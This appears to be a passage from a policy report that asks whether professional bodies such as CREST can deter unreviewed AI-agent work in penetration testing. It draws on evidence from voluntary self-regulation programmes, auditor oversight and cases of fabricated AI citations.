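The clearest known penalty for misusing AI at a large audit firm is an A$10,000 fine that KPMG's Australian firm imposed on a partner for using an AI tool to answer a test in an internal course about AI. The fine became public in early 2026. The firm had caught more than two dozen other staff using AI to cheat in internal tests since July 2025. The case is evidence of a firm policing its own people rather than of a regulator doing so.

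Regulators have punished ordinary exam cheating much more heavily than CREST did in the NCC Group affair. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined EY $100 million because audit staff had cheated on ethics exams and the firm had withheld evidence from investigators. In 2024 the PCAOB fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million for widespread answer sharing and for making false statements about it. Both cases involved far more people than the NCC Group affair, and both firms misled the regulator, so the heavier penalties don't show that CREST was too soft. But a regulator with legal powers can impose much larger penalties, and a fine of that size would deter a firm even if it were unlikely to be caught.

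### A refund and a warning letter

Clients and government inspectors have imposed some of the clearest consequences for unreviewed AI work. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm delivered a report, under a contract worth about A$440,000, on a computer system that the government used to penalise welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version disclosing that it had used a language model, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

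The government could get money back under its contract without a professional body finding that Deloitte had broken a rule. A refund alone is a weak deterrent, since a firm that gets caught still keeps part of its fee. The worldwide publicity probably hurt Deloitte more than the refund did.

The second example involves AI agents directly. In October 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The owner told inspectors the company had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records, which set out how to make each product. In its warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the FDA found that the company had broken federal rules by failing to review those documents.

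The inspectors also found that Purolea had sold its drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, that is, showing that it reliably produced what it was supposed to. Purolea replied that it hadn't known of this legal requirement because, in the words of the FDA's letter, the agent "never told you it was required". Only a reviewer who knew the rules independently of the agent would have spotted the omission.

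According to the trade magazine Manufacturing Chemist, the letter is believed to be the first FDA enforcement action to name misuse of AI in drug manufacturing as a violation. The FDA applied an existing regulation, which makes a company's quality unit responsible for approving procedures and specifications, whoever or whatever drafts them. This supports the case for general duties.

The letter is less useful as evidence of how severely the FDA would punish AI misuse alone. Inspectors also found insects and filth in the factory, drugs released without tests for harmful microbes, and unapproved products for shingles and genital herpes, so the FDA would surely have acted even if Purolea hadn't used AI agents. The letter imposed no fine, and Purolea had already stopped production. But the FDA threatened to seize products, seek a court order and withhold future approvals, and it can carry out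 those threats even if a company doesn't value its good opinion. CREST has no comparable power over a firm that is willing to leave.

### Why a bad brief surfaces and a bad test may not

In a court case, the opposing lawyer reads the brief, wants to find mistakes in it and can look up a citation in minutes. A judge then decides whether the lawyer's objection is right. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and legal claims. The plaintiffs' lawyers admitted using AI without checking its citations and filed a correction the next day. The defendants noticed that the correction had only removed the quotation marks and left the false descriptions of the cases in place.

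Even in court, an invented case is easier to catch than a real one that doesn't support the argument, because catching the latter means reading the case. As models invent fewer cases, misused real ones may make up more of the remaining mistakes. Much legal work also has no opponent checking it. If an agent leaves a vital clause out of a supply contract, the omission may go unnoticed until the two companies are in a dispute.

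A penetration test has no opponent either. The client keeps the report confidential and usually learns of a missed flaw only if a criminal uses it. The client then has to show that the flaw existed during the test and was within the agreed scope, and that a competent tester would have found it. By then the testing firm may have deleted the agent's log.

Suppose the firm from the first example runs 50 tests a year without proper review, and five of them miss a serious flaw. Attackers exploit one in 20 of those flaws, causing 0.25 break-ins a year. One client in five traces the break-in to the test and complains to CREST, and CREST removes the firm in half of those cases. The yearly chance of removal is then 2.5%, or once in 40 years. The expected loss is £12,500, well below the £40,000 the firm saves.

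These figures are invented too, and false alarms would bring some complaints sooner. But the chance of punishment is the product of several chances, so it can be very low even when none of them is. Raising one of them may not help much. If CREST removed every firm in such cases, the chance of punishment would rise only to 5%.

Inspection avoids most of this chain because it doesn't depend on a break-in. If CREST chose 40 of its roughly 500 members at random each year and examined their records of work with agents, each firm would face an 8% chance of inspection. That would be just enough to offset the saving in the example if inspectors always noticed when review was missing and CREST always removed the firms responsible. If inspectors noticed only half the time, CREST would need to inspect 80 firms a year.

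### Whether few cases mean good conduct

Defenders of professional bodies can reply that few punishments may mean few breaches. CREST assesses firms before it admits them, and a firm that does poor work may lose clients long before it loses its accreditation. Firms also settle many complaints directly, as CREST asks them to. Charlotin makes a similar point about lawyers, telling Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered".

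A low number of complaints may mean that firms are careful or that clients can't judge the work. The Institution of Structural Engineers, for instance, reports that complaints involve only 0.1% of its members a year, but clients may be unable to tell whether a beam is strong enough. The institution at least publishes the figure, along with penalties that rise from guidance and training orders to a five-year suspension and expulsion.

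Random inspections would separate the two explanations. If CREST inspected 40 firms and found proper review at all of them, it would be unlikely that more than about 7% of its members were skipping it. The scarcity of complaints would then suggest that firms were reviewing work properly. If eight of the 40 had no real review, the true share would probably be between a tenth and a third, and the scarcity of complaints would mean that clients couldn't see the problem. Tests on practice networks with planted flaws could similarly show how often firms reviewed work but did it badly.

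Without naming firms, CREST could also publish how many complaints about AI it receives, how many it upholds, how long they take to resolve and what happens to the firms involved. The figures would be easier to interpret alongside the number of tests in which members used agents, since five upheld complaints would be alarming among 100 such tests but reassuring among 50,000. Insurers could add the number of claims against testing firms, because a client that has suffered a break-in may sue without contacting CREST.

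Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves could help test whether punishment works. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI tools. Fear of punishment could produce the same pattern, but people who represent themselves use many of the same tools and can't be struck off. Professional discipline would be a more likely explanation if lawyers' errors fell much faster than theirs, while a similar fall in both groups would suggest that better tools probably explain most of the decline.

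## Whether earlier voluntary programmes changed conduct

For more than 25 years, researchers have made comparisons like the one between lawyers and people who represent themselves. They usually compare firms in older industries that joined a voluntary programme with firms that didn't. CREST's AI rules are too new to study this way, so for now the older programmes are the best guide to whether joining a programme changes what a firm does.

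### Why members are hard to compare with non-members

Suppose firms with CREST's AI accreditation miss 10% of the flaws in a network and other firms miss 20%. The accreditation may have made its holders more thorough. Or thorough firms may have been more willing to apply, in which case they would have missed 10% anyway. Economists call this self-selection, and it can also hide a programme's benefits. If firms with poor records join to repair their reputations, members may still do worse than non-members after the programme has helped them.

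It is better to compare how much each group changed. Suppose that in the year before the accredited firms joined, they missed 14% of flaws and the other firms missed 24%. Both groups would then have improved by four percentage points, perhaps because everyone's agents got better, and accreditation would seem to have added nothing. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would have improved by the same amount without the programme.

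Some studies use fixed effects, which give every plant its own baseline so that lasting differences between plants do not affect the estimate. But researchers can then estimate the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left during the study, and there may be very few of them.

Other researchers look for an outside event that pushes a firm to join without directly changing the conduct they are studying. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, give the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining an environmental programme becomes cheaper, and membership then also covers its plant in Louisiana. The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana, so a change there can be attributed to membership. This reasoning fails if Dow develops cleaner technology in New Jersey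 and then installs it in Louisiana.

### Responsible Care before outside checks

The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so well-run ones suffered for the failures of others. At the end of the 1980s, the industry's US trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

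According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), members had to follow ten guiding principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company choose how much to reduce and how, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

Every year, each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one.

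King and Lenox could test the programme because US law requires factories to report how much of each toxic chemical they release. They studied 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant its size in the same part of the industry.

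Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. After 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used fixed effects, so they are cautious about concluding that membership did harm, though they are more confident that it didn't help.

Over the same decade, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. But non-members improved faster after the programme began, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that non-members may have improved faster because the programme drew outsiders' attention to them. An association that looked only at its own members could honestly have presented the fall in emissions as a success.

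The fixed-effects result is less informative than it looks, because few firms changed their membership. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also found that plants had inconsistently reported changes in their production, which King and Lenox used to estimate plant size in some years. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report 0.8, 8 or 80.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to solve the selection problem with the method in the Dow example. In their final analysis of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across the sample, so this increase offset more than three years of decline. In an earlier version with fewer plants, they found no average change in pollution relative to plant size in most tests and a rise of 7–9%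 in a few. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but neither version showed that the programme reduced pollution.

King and Lenox argue that a programme to reduce pollution could increase it because membership gave companies a kind of insurance. A company accused of damaging the environment could cite the programme as proof that it followed accepted practice, and outsiders who couldn't measure its pollution might then leave it alone. Similarly, in security testing, a manufacturer that would have asked an unaccredited firm for its agent's log might not ask a firm with CREST's badge.

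Responsible Care seems to have done much better on accidents. In a sample of 2,963 plants over the same years, membership reduced accidents by an estimated 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69%. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants.

Companies' own interests probably explain some of the difference. An explosion destroys the company's equipment and stops its production, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A code that teaches managers how to avoid explosions gives them something they already want. If security firms respond similarly, CREST's rules will do more to stop agents from crashing clients' servers, which clients notice at once, than to stop agents from leaving half the network unexamined.

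### What changed when outside certification became compulsory

*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes how the chemical association eventually replaced self-assessment with audits by independent, accredited firms. The association announced the change in 2002, launched the new system in 2005 and gave members until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. The audits cover a company's headquarters and plants, and the company has to renew its certificate every three years.

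Critics had wanted this reform, and it created a good natural experiment because every member had to accept it at about the same time. In the final version of their paper, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared emissions at 821 member and non-member plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that compulsory certification had, on average, no statistically discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison for 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

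In the 2013 draft, the estimated effect of certification depends on the measure. In a simple comparison of averages, certification narrowed the emissions gap between members' plants and others by about 58,000 pounds. But members' plants had higher emissions to begin with, so the same percentage cut would remove more pounds. In percentage terms, emissions fell no faster at certified plants. Vidovic and colleagues found some signs of an effect in 2009 and 2010, which would fit a reform that takes several years to work, but the signs weren't strong enough to change the average result.

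Neither study proves that certification was useless. A plant's yearly emissions vary so much that they can hide a modest effect, and both studies measured what certification added to an existing programme, not the value of the whole programme. By 2002, government rules also covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so non-members had to do many of the same things. An outside check might add more in security testing, where no law requires an uncertified firm to supervise its agents.

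What the auditors check may matter more. The chemical companies' certificates, like ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for AI management, covered a management system rather than its results, so a company with high emissions could pass if it had an orderly plan for managing them. These studies give little reason to expect that firms would miss fewer flaws if CREST added outside auditors who checked only whether a firm had a procedure for reviewing findings.

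### Certificates for environmental and quality management

The chemical association modelled its certificate on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management from 1996. A facility seeking the certificate reviews its environmental practices, draws up a plan, assigns responsibilities and sets out how it will correct problems. It can declare its own compliance, but the standard's publisher strongly encourages an outside audit. Setting up the system and having it audited could cost from $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility.

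Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), studied about 3,700 US facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. They found that certified facilities spent less time in breach of government rules than they would have without certification. The comparison accounted for each facility's earlier record and for the possibility that better-behaved facilities were more likely to seek certification.

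This is one of the more encouraging results for voluntary programmes. Potoski and Prakash think outside audits discourage facilities from knowingly breaking the rules, while the management system helps those that break them out of ignorance, though they had no direct evidence of why the standard worked. Purolea, the drug company that said its AI agent had never told it about a legal requirement, would be an example of a company breaking the rules out of ignorance.

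The outcome Potoski and Prakash measured also depends on inspectors finding violations. They interviewed nine state and federal regulators, all of whom saw ISO 14001 as a sign of some commitment to the environment. If inspectors trusted certified facilities more and looked less closely, those facilities' records would improve even if their conduct didn't. One official said that very few regulators would give a certified facility "an auto pass", so this probably doesn't explain the whole result.

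A plant can obey the law and still pollute heavily. In their review of earlier work, Vidovic and colleagues report that a separate study by Potoski and Prakash found larger cuts in emissions at certified facilities, as did the economist Michael Toffel using another method. King and others found that outsiders could learn about a facility's efforts from its certification, but that certification wasn't correlated with reductions in its emissions. Vidovic and colleagues give little weight to several earlier, favourable studies based on questionnaires, partly because the managers who answered had probably also decided to seek the certificate. CREST's surveys of its own members have the same weakness.

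Some of the disagreement may come from treating all certified facilities alike. Facilities that implemented ISO 14001 thoroughly had better environmental performance than uncertified ones. Those that implemented it poorly did not, and neither did certified facilities as a whole. The theory of symbolic compliance predicts this pattern, which suggests that an average can hide a real benefit for firms that take a standard seriously. However, good managers may both follow the standard closely and reduce pollution for other reasons, so this comparison may overstate the standard's effect.

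Potoski and Prakash (2014) found in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* that the effect of ISO 14001 depends on how strict a country's own environmental rules are. A good result for CREST in Britain, where the NCSC and the Bank of England are demanding customers, might therefore not be repeated in a country where no public body takes an interest in testing.

ISO 9001, the equivalent standard for quality management, is closer to what CREST checks because it concerns how reliably a firm delivers its work. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted the standard with similar ones that didn't. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards.

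That is a good reason for a company to want the certificate, but weaker evidence of better work. Certified companies may have survived because their products improved, or because large customers buy only from certified suppliers. Matching also can't account for differences the researchers didn't observe, such as an owner's long-term plans. An owner who expects to close next year has little reason to pay for a certificate.

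### Early and late joiners

Firms that join a voluntary programme early may behave differently from those that join later. In the 1990s, the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry ran Climate Challenge, a voluntary programme to reduce greenhouse gases. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, found that utilities that joined late were more likely than early joiners to cooperate only symbolically rather than in substance.

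Delmas and Montes-Sancho attribute this to the different pressures on early and late joiners. A company that helps to start a programme has a stake in its success, since failure could bring the regulation that the programme was meant to prevent. Once the programme is well known, staying out looks bad, and a company can avoid that by signing up and doing little. Their study covered a single programme in a heavily regulated industry, but the ISO 14001 studies that Vidovic and colleagues review also found better environmental performance among early adopters.

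A study of CREST's first ten firms could therefore make the AI accreditation look better than it will be once 200 firms have it. If banks and government departments begin to require the accreditation, many later applicants will join only because they need the contract. A requirement could still be worthwhile, since it would also reach firms that would never have volunteered, but CREST should track each year's new members separately and check the later ones at least as closely as the first.

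### Keeping out firms that want only the name

Jennifer Nash, who has studied the environmental codes of US trade associations, observes that these codes appeared only in industries that the public and government thought lacked self-control, couldn't be trusted or were inherently unsafe. An association in such an industry wants as many members as possible so that it can speak for the industry, but it also wants to exclude firms that would embarrass it. These aims conflict when a large firm with a poor record applies.

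*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes three problems with industry self-regulation. Some firms stay out but still benefit from the industry's improved reputation. Poor performers join to hide among better ones, and other members make less effort once they have joined. An entry test can keep out poor performers, but only continuing checks can deal with members that stop trying.

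In 2003, Lenox and Nash compared Responsible Care with three other trade associations' programmes and found that those with a credible threat of expulsion were less likely to attract the most polluting firms. The threat can have this effect even if expulsion is rare, because a firm that expects to be removed within a year has little reason to pay for membership.

American competition law limits rivals' ability to penalise one another jointly, which may make associations reluctant to punish their members. King and Lenox therefore suggest leaving sanctions to "informed outsiders", such as a state regulator or an independent certifier.

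### The nuclear industry's inspectors

The best-known success of self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). US nuclear utilities set it up to make their plants safer after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees describes how standards, operations and management changed across the industry over the following years.

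The title refers to the utilities' dependence on one another's safety. Another accident at any plant could have turned the public and Congress against all of them, so careful utilities had a strong interest in how careless ones were run. The industry gave INPO ample authority to press individual members for change, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's safety regulator.

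INPO inspects plants with teams that include people on loan from other utilities, who know from experience what a badly run control room looks like. The teams measure each plant against standards well above the legal minimum. James Ellis, a former chief executive of INPO, lists the main sources of its influence over a plant: inspectors brief the utility's chief executive personally, the plant gets a numerical grade, and a bad assessment, though kept confidential, brings pressure from the rest of the industry and can affect insurance rates.

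CREST also keeps its recommendations to members confidential, but a member that has to change its procedures faces no comparable pressure from rivals, who may never hear about it. INPO's experience suggests that a member's failure can have consequences even if the professional body keeps it from the public, as long as other members and insurers know about it.

INPO's members also answered to the NRC, which Rees calls the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The NRC licensed and inspected plants, fined companies for violations and could shut a plant down. GAO's 1991 audit, *Nuclear Regulation*, found that INPO had no legal authority over utilities and that the NRC didn't routinely use INPO's evaluations in place of government inspections. According to King and Lenox, INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a member. The NRC then carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered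 a shutdown.

INPO's effect on the industry's safety is harder to measure. Camacho notes in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO and that the country hasn't had a nuclear accident since INPO's creation. But because every utility is a member, there are no non-members for comparison. The NRC, plant operators and equipment makers also changed their practices after Three Mile Island, so the safety record can't be attributed to INPO alone.

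The absence of serious accidents is also weak evidence that INPO made reactors safer, because there would probably have been none either way. If 100 reactors each had a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious accident in any year, the chance of no accident in 45 years would be 64%. If INPO had cut that risk to a tenth, the chance would be 96%.

David Lochbaum (2008), a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, points to plants that deteriorated despite INPO. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Lochbaum argues that because INPO's standards are higher than the NRC's, any plant that falls below the legal minimum must already have fallen below INPO's. If INPO had enforced its standards successfully, he reasons, it would have stopped the decline before the plant broke the law. His criticism is fair, but he counts only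 the failures, and nobody outside INPO can easily count the plants that it put right in time.

INPO would be hard to copy in security testing. It had 27 members when the NRC described it, while CREST has more than 500. The nuclear utilities also faced little competition, so one could lend an engineer to inspect another without helping a rival. If a testing firm sent its best people to inspect a competitor, both firms would worry about revealing their methods, especially the one being inspected.

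An accident at one firm is also less likely to harm the others than it would be in the nuclear industry. If one firm's agent breaks into a hospital's systems by mistake, clients may lose confidence in AI testing generally, but they are more likely to hire a different firm. A much larger incident could change that. Camacho reports that several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join INPO, so it may be losing some of its influence as the industry changes. New companies selling autonomous testing tools could be just as reluctant to accept rules that established testers wrote.

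### How far results on pollution carry over

The chemical studies were possible because plants had to report their emissions whether or not they joined Responsible Care. King and Lenox warned that similar research would be almost impossible in many other industries. Their warning applies to AI use because no law makes a testing firm report how many flaws its agents miss or how often they act outside the agreed scope, and the firm itself may not know.

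Without such figures, CREST could wrongly credit accreditation for a fall in errors, as a chemical association might have wrongly credited its programme for the industry's 50% fall in emissions. AI models are improving quickly, so accredited firms' agents will probably make fewer errors next year whether or not accreditation contributes.

One advantage of the AI rules is that firms can comply with them quickly. Reducing a plant's emissions can require new equipment that takes years to plan and install, while a security firm can, within days, block out-of-scope addresses or set its agent to pause before each exploit. A study might therefore find an effect of CREST's rules much sooner than in the chemical industry. However, a firm can remove these safeguards just as quickly, and it is harder for an inspector to detect that a setting was changed before the visit than to check that a chimney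 has a scrubber.

The lesson about effort probably applies to AI agents better than the size of any estimate does. A firm that already profits from safer conduct may use a code as free advice, but one that would lose money by complying needs somebody to check the result. This is true of both chlorine manufacturers and penetration testers. A figure such as 15.9% is specific to its industry, so it would be a mistake to use it to predict how accreditation will affect agents.

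Researchers could run a good test of CREST's scheme if somebody plans it early. If more firms apply than CREST can assess at once, it could draw lots to decide which go first. The firms still waiting would be a fair comparison group because they would have volunteered too. Researchers could then hire both groups to test identical practice networks with planted flaws, without telling them which jobs were part of the study. The difference in missed flaws would measure the effect of accreditation on firms that want it, but not on firms that join only because a buyer insists.

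### Features of each programme

In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King argues that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members. He says that clear and impartial evaluation also seems necessary, and that successful programmes often use outside checkers and give members a forum for revising the rules. The table compares the main programmes on five features that the research suggests matter.

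| Programme | Outside checks | Expulsion | State backing | Shared reputation | Measurable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, before 2005 | None required | Possible, but unused | None for the codes | Strong | Yes: toxic emissions and accidents |
| Responsible Care, since 2005 | Yes: independent auditors | Possible | None for the codes, though law covers many of the same activities | Strong | Yes: toxic emissions and accidents |
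| ISO 14001 | Usually | A facility can lose its certificate | None directly; effect depends on national rules | Moderate: a known brand | Yes: emissions and legal violations |
| INPO | Yes: inspectors from INPO and other utilities | Pressure from members matters more | Strong: the NRC can close a plant | Very strong | Partly: grades, but serious accidents are rare |
| CREST's AI-enabled testing accreditation | Partly: CREST reviews documents and investigates complaints | Yes, but no announced use over AI | None directly; some public buyers require basic accreditation | Moderate | No |

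CREST's scheme has one advantage over the early Responsible Care, because it assesses a firm before accrediting it instead of accepting the firm's own report. Its power to remove members could also discourage careless firms from applying. Its greatest gap, shown in the last column, is that there is currently no public record of how many flaws agents miss, so nobody could find out if accreditation had no effect on that number. Under Responsible Care, researchers could look up members' emissions and discover that the programme wasn't working, even if the chemical association ignored those emissions.

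## Whether it matters who inspects and who pays

A factory that wants an ISO 14001 certificate usually chooses and pays its own auditor. The auditor works for a separate company, but that company wants the factory's business again. Financial audits and credit ratings often work the same way. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write that in every market they know of, the audited party hires its auditor directly. They ran an experiment to find out what happens when it doesn't.

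### Reassigning the auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to send the regulator a yearly report from an outside auditor. The plants chose and paid their auditors, though the regulator certified them, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could revoke their certificates for false reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings.

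Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator for two years on a sample of 473 plants. They left about half in the old system, chosen at random, and made four changes for the rest:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor by lot.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
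- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned more.

Repeat visits showed that auditors in the old system often passed plants that were over the legal limit. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, but the colleges found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings wrongly showed a plant within the limit.

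Duflo and colleagues found about 80% fewer false passes under the new system. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the new one. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The estimate shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator mostly saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest report.

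The experiment can't show which change caused the improvement, because every plant in the new system got the first three together and the bonus a year later. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could accept higher pay and still skip the readings if nobody checked them. Checks alone would leave plants free to hire auditors known for leniency, and a randomly assigned auditor would still do poor work if the fee didn't cover doing it properly. There is weaker evidence for the separate effects of the bonus and the repeat visits. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, though something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors whose readings the colleges had recently repeated also became more accurate at plants in the old system, but not at plants in the new one. There is no good reason to expect an 80% improvement from a scheme that copies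 only the central pool.

### When auditors reviewed one another

The evidence from American auditing covers a longer period but is less tidy. From the late 1970s the profession regulated itself, and firms that audited public companies had another auditor review their work every three years. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, collected 1,001 of these reviews. In 914 of them the reviewer was another audit firm, usually one that the reviewed firm had picked. Two firms couldn't review each other, but critics still called the system "clubby".

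In December 2001 Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review. Shortly afterwards Andersen admitted shredding documents about its audit of Enron, the energy company that had just collapsed. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB to inspect the auditors of public companies.

Clients seem to have learned something new from reviews under the old system, even though Andersen's review makes that system look worthless and reviewers may have missed a great deal. Hilary and Lennox counted how many clients each firm gained and lost in the year after its review, leaving Andersen out. Client numbers rose by 3.5% after a clean opinion and fell by 6.8% after one of the two worst grades. Clients hadn't moved in the year before the opinions came out, and they reacted to weaknesses they couldn't have seen for themselves.

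The critics were still right about the danger of letting firms choose their reviewers. *Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) tracked firms through consecutive reviews. Of the 26 firms with a bad opinion, 18 (69%) changed reviewer before the next review, compared with 283 of the 881 others (32%). Bad opinions were rare (64 of 1,982), but they were public and lost firms clients, so firms had a good reason to look for a gentler reviewer.

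Clients took less notice of the PCAOB, the independent inspector, than of peer reviewers. Lennox and Pittman examined 545 PCAOB inspection reports and found no clear sign that firms with bad reports lost clients or that firms with good ones gained them. They attribute this to the reports' format. Peer reviewers had published an overall grade and their criticisms of a firm's quality control. The PCAOB gave no overall grade, and by law its criticisms of quality control stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

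The secrecy matters for AI because a badly supervised agent is mainly a quality-control problem. If an audit firm approved an agent for 300 audits without testing it properly, the PCAOB might find out and make the firm fix the problem, and the firm's clients might never hear about it.

### What outside inspection did to audits

Inspection reports that clients ignore can still change how auditors work. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) examines audits of internal controls, the checks a company uses to keep its accounts accurate. In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to concentrate on whether auditors were testing these controls properly. Audit firms with more audits that inspectors found deficient later reported serious control weaknesses at more of their clients. The predicted chance of such a finding was 2.0% at a firm with few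 deficient audits and 5.2% at a firm with many.

The extra findings tended to go to companies that had also misstated their accounts, which suggests that the auditors were looking harder, not just failing more clients to please the inspectors. Fees rose as well, at least at the big firms that the PCAOB inspects every year, so clients probably paid for some of the additional work.

All American auditors of public companies face inspection, so DeFond and Lennox had no uninspected American firms for comparison. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) avoids this problem by comparing foreign auditors. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, but some governments refuse it access. Auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in controls, and their clients manipulated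 earnings less. The two groups had looked similar before inspections began. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett report in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* that investors also responded more strongly to companies' earnings news after public oversight started.

This is better evidence than anything available on Responsible Care's outside auditors, but it doesn't isolate the effect of independence. The PCAOB also brought full-time inspectors and the power to punish, and a peer review program with both might have achieved some of the same improvement.

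### An inspector under political pressure

The PCAOB gets its money from fees on public companies, not from audit firms, but it depends on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which appoints its board and approves its budget. Under the second Trump administration the SEC has replaced all but one of the board's members, cut the budget and required a smaller staff.

In August 2026 the PCAOB published its latest reports on the Big Four audit firms. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 8% of the audits they examined, down from 20% a year earlier and 26% the year before that. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5%. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds of the overall fall being chance at 1 in 14,000, and estimates that the earlier trend would have lowered the rate only to 14–17%.

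Ruling out chance leaves several explanations. The firms may have improved, the PCAOB may have picked easier audits, or the board or the SEC may have removed findings that the inspectors proposed. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests interference, partly because the PCAOB published no analysis of the improvement, although it had published one for a smaller improvement the year before. The post acknowledges that this is speculation, and the law keeps the relevant documents secret. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the firms improved or the inspections became more lenient. They would have the same trouble interpreting a sudden fall in AI-related breaches at any professional body that kept its working papers secret.

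### Seals that websites bought

Evidence from the early web gives some support to the earlier argument about adverse selection, that an easy badge attracts the firms that most need one. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman studied sites that paid TRUSTe for a privacy seal. A separate service had tested a very large number of sites automatically, for instance by signing up with a new email address and seeing how much spam arrived. About 5% of the sites with the seal were found to be untrustworthy, more than twice the rate among sites without it.

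A visitor who took the seal as a good sign would have been wrong on average, though the comparison doesn't show that the seal made any site worse. Sites also paid for a seal from the Better Business Bureau, which had stricter entry requirements, and those sites were slightly safer than average, so payment alone doesn't explain the result.

TRUSTe's later checks were patchy too, and the websites it certified had no reason to complain about missed reviews. In 2014 TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle a US Federal Trade Commission complaint alleging that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised.

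### Certified firms that criminals broke into

Payment-card security is closer to CREST's field. Visa, Mastercard and the other card companies require firms that handle card data to meet a common security standard. Large firms usually prove they meet it by hiring an assessor from an approved list. The firm chooses and pays the assessor, much as plants did in Gujarat.

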